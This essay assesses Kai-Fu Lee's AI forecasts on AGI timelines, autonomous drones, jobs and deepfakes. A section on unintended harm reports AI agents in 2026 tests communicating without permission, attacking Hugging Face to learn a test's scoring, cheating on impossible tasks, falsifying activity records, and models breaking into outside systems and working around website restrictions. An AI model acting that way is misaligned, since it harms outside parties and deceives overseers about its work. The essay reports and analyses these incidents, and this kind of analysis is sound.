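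An AI's lack of emotions would be even weaker evidence about how dangerous it is. The software that Lee blames for social media's harms can make money without wanting it. A program that predicts what will frighten or flatter people can manipulate them without feeling what they feel. If emotions do matter to safety, it may be because compassion restrains people, and then a very capable system without compassion would be more worrying.

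### Forecasts of 2027 and forecasts of 2050

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gives some of the earliest dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. The forecast for AI researchers assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. The group wants such a slowdown and uses the forecast to argue for one.

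Lifland and colleagues' most important evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent in even their most aggressive model.

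The forecast could easily be too early. It relies heavily on one rough estimate about one company. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had expected. They later revised that figure to about 75 percent. The AI Futures Project's dates also change considerably. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automating software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

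Speeding up research is also different from doing all of it. METR (2026) thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports an early answer of "No" from another Epoch test.

Even if what the AI Futures Project forecasts happens a decade late, Lee would still be wrong under any definition of AGI that leaves out feelings. His rate of one breakthrough in sixty years describes the work of human researchers, so it will no longer apply if AI takes over AI research.

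The other side comes from a larger group. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The panel also has "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that does two things:

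- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, both after 2041. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the median expert's views taken together would imply about a 20 percent chance by 2039, perhaps 25 percent by 2041, and even odds only in the late 2050s. The typical expert's forecast therefore still supports Lee's conclusion, though for a milestone that doesn't include consciousness.

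The estimate of a quarter may be too low. The survey also asked experts to forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert needs. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less. He has himself argued that AGI will come early, and progress on tests is not the same as progress in every occupation. But the panel also answered before the autumn's results, which would probably have led it to forecast earlier dates.

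80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five kinds of experts, concludes that every group has shortened its estimates and that none seems especially reliable. On that evidence, it is still reasonable to think AGI is unlikely by 2041, but that view needs better support than a count of breakthroughs.

### New evidence or an easier test?

Lee's current definition sets a much lower bar than the panel's, though the two sound similar. He expects AI to be better than 90 percent of people at 90 percent of tasks by about 2030, while the panel requires a system to beat 90th-percentile professionals. Most people are bad at most jobs, so a mediocre tax lawyer is better at tax law than 90 percent of the population but nowhere near the top tenth of tax lawyers. Lee's forecast of 2030 and the panel's of 2050 may therefore be much closer than they appear.

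Claims about current AI face the same difficulty. According to Mowshowitz, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because it does some things superbly and others poorly. Whether such a system counts as AGI depends on whether the definition requires good performance on average or in every occupation.

Some of Lee's change of mind clearly reflects evidence. He said in 2024 that he had been wrong to think AGI needed several more huge breakthroughs, and reasoning results since then suggest he was right to change his mind. Expecting to need fewer breakthroughs would have brought his date forward under any definition of AGI based on what a system can do. But he has not given a new date for AI "matching human intelligence in every way".

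The change in Lee's forecast therefore can't be split into years due to new evidence and years due to the easier definition. New evidence explains why he stopped counting breakthroughs, while the easier definition lets him name a date as close as 2030 without deciding whether a machine can love. In the AI Impacts surveys, two ways of asking about full automation produced dates 69 years apart, which shows how much wording alone can change a forecast.

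## Was it right to put near-term harms first?

Lee could be wrong about when AGI will arrive and still be right about which dangers deserve attention first, provided the dangers he chose are real. He also argued that people, rather than AI, cause these dangers, and that worry about AGI draws attention away from them.

### The thousand-dollar assassin

In his *Atlantic* essay, Lee defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that searches for a person, decides to attack and kills, all without human involvement. He worries most about the price. He thought an experienced hobbyist could build an assassin drone for less than $1,000, and that a swarm of 10,000 drones able to wipe out half a city might cost as little as $10 million. The second figure is just 10,000 times the first, with nothing added for launching or coordinating the swarm.

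Cheap autonomous weapons would remove several restraints on killing. An attacker using a drone doesn't have to be willing to die, as a suicide bomber does. Retaliation deters nobody if the victim can't tell who attacked. And once a country expects its rivals to build such weapons, it will feel compelled to build them too. Lee also saw benefits in machines that could fight in place of soldiers and help a responsible military avoid hitting civilians.

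Lee overstated how far autonomous weapons had come. He cited the 2018 drone attack on Venezuela's president as proof that assassin drones already existed, but people flew those drones by remote control, so they don't meet his own definition of an autonomous weapon.

The war in Ukraine has since brought weapons much closer to full autonomy. When 117 Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airbases in June 2025, people chose the targets. But a drone that had locked on could finish the strike even if jamming cut off its operator, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which draws on the *New York Times*, reports that Ukrainian investigators believe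 they can prove Russia lets AI choose the final target. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but its investigators examined wreckage from several attacks.

*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that both armies use AI-powered drones. President Zelenskyy has said that AI might be directing combat decisions as early as 2027. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that the incentives of battle will end human targeting completely. Lee had expected this, writing that a country trying to win would not accept the delay of having a person approve each attack. Jamming gives armies another reason to remove human operators, since a fully autonomous drone doesn't depend on contact with one.

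The untraceable attack that Lee feared could escalate to nuclear war has not happened. The war in Ukraine is a poor test of that fear because both sides already know whom they are fighting. The investigators had to work out whether a person or a program had picked the target, which supports another of Lee's worries, that nobody would know how to check whether an army was obeying the rules.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, disputes the idea of an arms race between the United States and China. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he noted that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the American defence budget, and he described a competition over which military can adopt the technology better. But the main attraction of autonomous weapons is that they're cheap, so spending is a weak measure of whether countries are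 racing to build them.

Lee also expected regulators to struggle with definitions, and they have. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes more than ten years of talks under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Governments agree that the laws of war apply and that people must remain responsible, but they disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. India, Japan and Singapore want the term to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets by themselves, because a looser definition might include guided missiles. Most other states think this definition is too narrow. Lee's definition is close to it and would exclude the Ukrainian drones of June 2025.

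On 21 November 2026 the convention's 128 members agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Earlier that week, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, had reported a large majority in favour of binding rules. But every decision requires consensus, and the United States and Russia are reluctant. In 2021 Lee had named both countries, along with the United Kingdom, as the main obstacle to a ban.

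### Jobs and deepfakes

Lee's forecasts about work are easier to check, and the boldest has held up badly. According to Ma (2024), in *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*, Lee said in 2017 that AI would probably replace half of all human jobs, and later said this would happen within ten years. In March 2024, with three years left, he called the forecast "uncannily accurate". He was more cautious in ITU's *2041 envisioned*, an interview with the UN's telecommunications agency shortly before the book came out, where he said AI would replace 30 to 40 percent of jobs in the next twenty years.

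2027 is less than a month away. The United States has about 160 million jobs, so half would be 80 million, and AI has replaced far fewer than that.

Even the slower forecast, if spread evenly over twenty years, implies that AI would have replaced 7.5 to 10 percent of jobs by now, or 12 to 16 million in the United States. Companies usually adopt a technology slowly at first, so the forecast for 2041 could still come true, but the one for 2027 almost certainly won't.

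Employment totals can't show exactly how many jobs AI has replaced. Jobs disappear for many reasons besides AI, and a steady total can hide displacement. If software replaces a clerk who then becomes a care worker, Lee would count a replaced job, but the total would stay the same.

He also changed his mind about who would lose their jobs first. In 2021 his examples included simple assembly work, deliveries and waiting tables, as well as customer service and telemarketing. By 2024 he thought white-collar jobs would disappear faster than blue-collar ones. He was right to put job loss on his list, since most of the AI companies he backed were selling ways to replace people. But his forecast for 2027 exaggerated how fast jobs would disappear and, by his own later account, he had partly misjudged which ones would go first.

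His claim about deepfakes has better support. He told ITU that human eyes could "barely tell the difference between real and fake". *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 studies with about 86,000 participants, who were right 55.5 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval ran from 48.9 to 62.1 percent, so they may have done no better than chance. These experiments did not measure how much damage deepfakes do.

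### Harm that nobody intended

*AI 2041* says its perils were "not inflicted by AI, but by humans". That describes deepfake fraud well enough, because someone intends the harm. It is a weaker description of the insurance program in the first story, because the company chose the program's goal but may not have intended the side effects. The same applies to any system with what Lee calls a "maniacal focus" on its corporate goal (in a passage quoted by Goodreads readers).

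In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated without permission, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

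Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents looked for ways to cheat when they could not pass honestly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents also falsified small parts of their activity records because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers.

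Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and so much material that they had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse it. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded a related compromise of its own systems. The number of agents involved is therefore better established than their motives.

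Anthropic had incidents too. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three models broke into the systems of three organisations after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test connected to the internet. The company had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents are weaker evidence about the versions people ordinarily use.

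Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, reports that the company's model Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case in which a model sent a police department a tip about a homicide. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

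Lee could reply that these incidents were careless use, which his sentence covers. OpenAI set impossible tasks and failed to isolate its agents, and Anthropic and its partner misunderstood each other. But if every unintended action by an AI system counts as human carelessness, no accident could prove him wrong. His claim is more useful for assigning responsibility, since a company should answer for what its systems do, than for preventing accidents. Screening out malicious users would have stopped none of these incidents, because no malicious user was involved.

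The incidents also bear on Russell's argument that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources. The agents sought information and access because these would help them pass a test. But some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which suggests that capable systems won't always try to stay switched on. Russell's coffee-fetching robot probably wouldn't do this, but it is consistent with his reasoning, in which survival matters only as a means to a goal.

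None of this amounts to an existential threat. The agents were trying to beat a test, and the attack wound down once many of their runs had ended. There is no sign that they sought power for any other purpose, or that people could not stop them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot", and possibly the last one. Whether that is right depends on how much more capable systems become and how well developers contain them, neither of which can be predicted from a single incident. The attack does show that loss of control, in the limited sense of harmful behaviour nobody intended, belonged on Lee's list.

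### Does fear of AGI distract people?

The best-known argument for putting near-term harms first comes from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who have little else in common with Lee. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models, lists the four as its authors. The 2023 pause letter cited the paper in its first footnote, and they published a reply within days.

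They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media, but objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds". They thought this exaggerated what the products could do and drew attention away from the companies selling them. They wanted regulators to address harms that were already happening: exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They proposed that companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Like Lee, they blamed people, but they specifically blamed the AI industry, in which he invests.

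Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. New methods may appear quickly, but organisations take much longer to build products, test them and rearrange work around them, so people have time to respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a system with a badly chosen goal would get the chance to do enormous damage. They expect companies to require AI to prove reliable in less important work before letting it run anything important, and a program that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early. The 2026 incidents weaken this argument somewhat, because OpenAI's agents reached another company's systems even though OpenAI had not put them in charge of anything important. But the episode also gave OpenAI an early failure to learn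 from, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect to happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that policies based on superintelligence may themselves do harm. If governments restrict powerful models to a handful of companies and AI turns out to be a normal technology, they will have concentrated power and weakened competition needlessly. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whichever model an attacker uses. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message regardless of what wrote it.

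That argument doesn't depend on the public being distracted, but the *Stochastic Parrots* reply does raise a concern about attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested for such distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how concerned participants were about different risks.

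Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, even though that concern started high enough to fall. At least for the public, the simplest version of the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from immediate harms looks wrong.

The experiments tested only a few headlines, not years of news coverage, and they didn't test legislators, who have limited time, or funders, who have limited money. The talks on autonomous weapons offer a little evidence about governments. The talks had been going on for years before the extinction warnings of 2023, and Bruun and colleagues attribute the deadlock to disagreements between states with different interests, which would exist even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

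### Preparing for a danger that may be distant

A danger decades away can deserve work now if preparation is slow and the damage would be permanent. If learning to control AGI takes ten years, and there is a one in ten chance of AGI arriving between ten and twenty years from now, then waiting ten years to start means a one in ten chance of facing it unprepared. Acting late on job loss also does harm, but a government can still pay or retrain people afterwards, whereas it can do nothing after an extinction.

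This reasoning needs limits, because otherwise it would justify early work on any catastrophe someone can imagine. There should be a plausible account of how the danger would arise, and something useful to do about it. Researchers still have no dangerous AGI to test safeguards on, but they can study why some current agents break rules while pursuing a goal.

Some safeguards help in either case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Such records could reveal a biased hiring program or an agent that evades its restrictions. Limiting what a system can reach helps against both hackers and accidents. Anthropic has restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, according to IANS.

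Being able to interrupt a system matters for drones as well as for agents. According to the summary of his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely but calls "circuit breakers" vital. Circuit breakers were Lee's favourite example too, but they are only useful if someone installs them beforehand, and an army that removes the operator to gain speed has little reason to add a safeguard that slows the weapon down.

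Other measures address only near-term harms, as labels on synthetic video do, or only the risk from superintelligence, as in the case of research on controlling it, which won't help clerks who lose their jobs. Open release, which Lee favours, can reduce near-term harms while increasing the long-term risk, because it spreads power more widely but leaves nobody able to recall a dangerous model.
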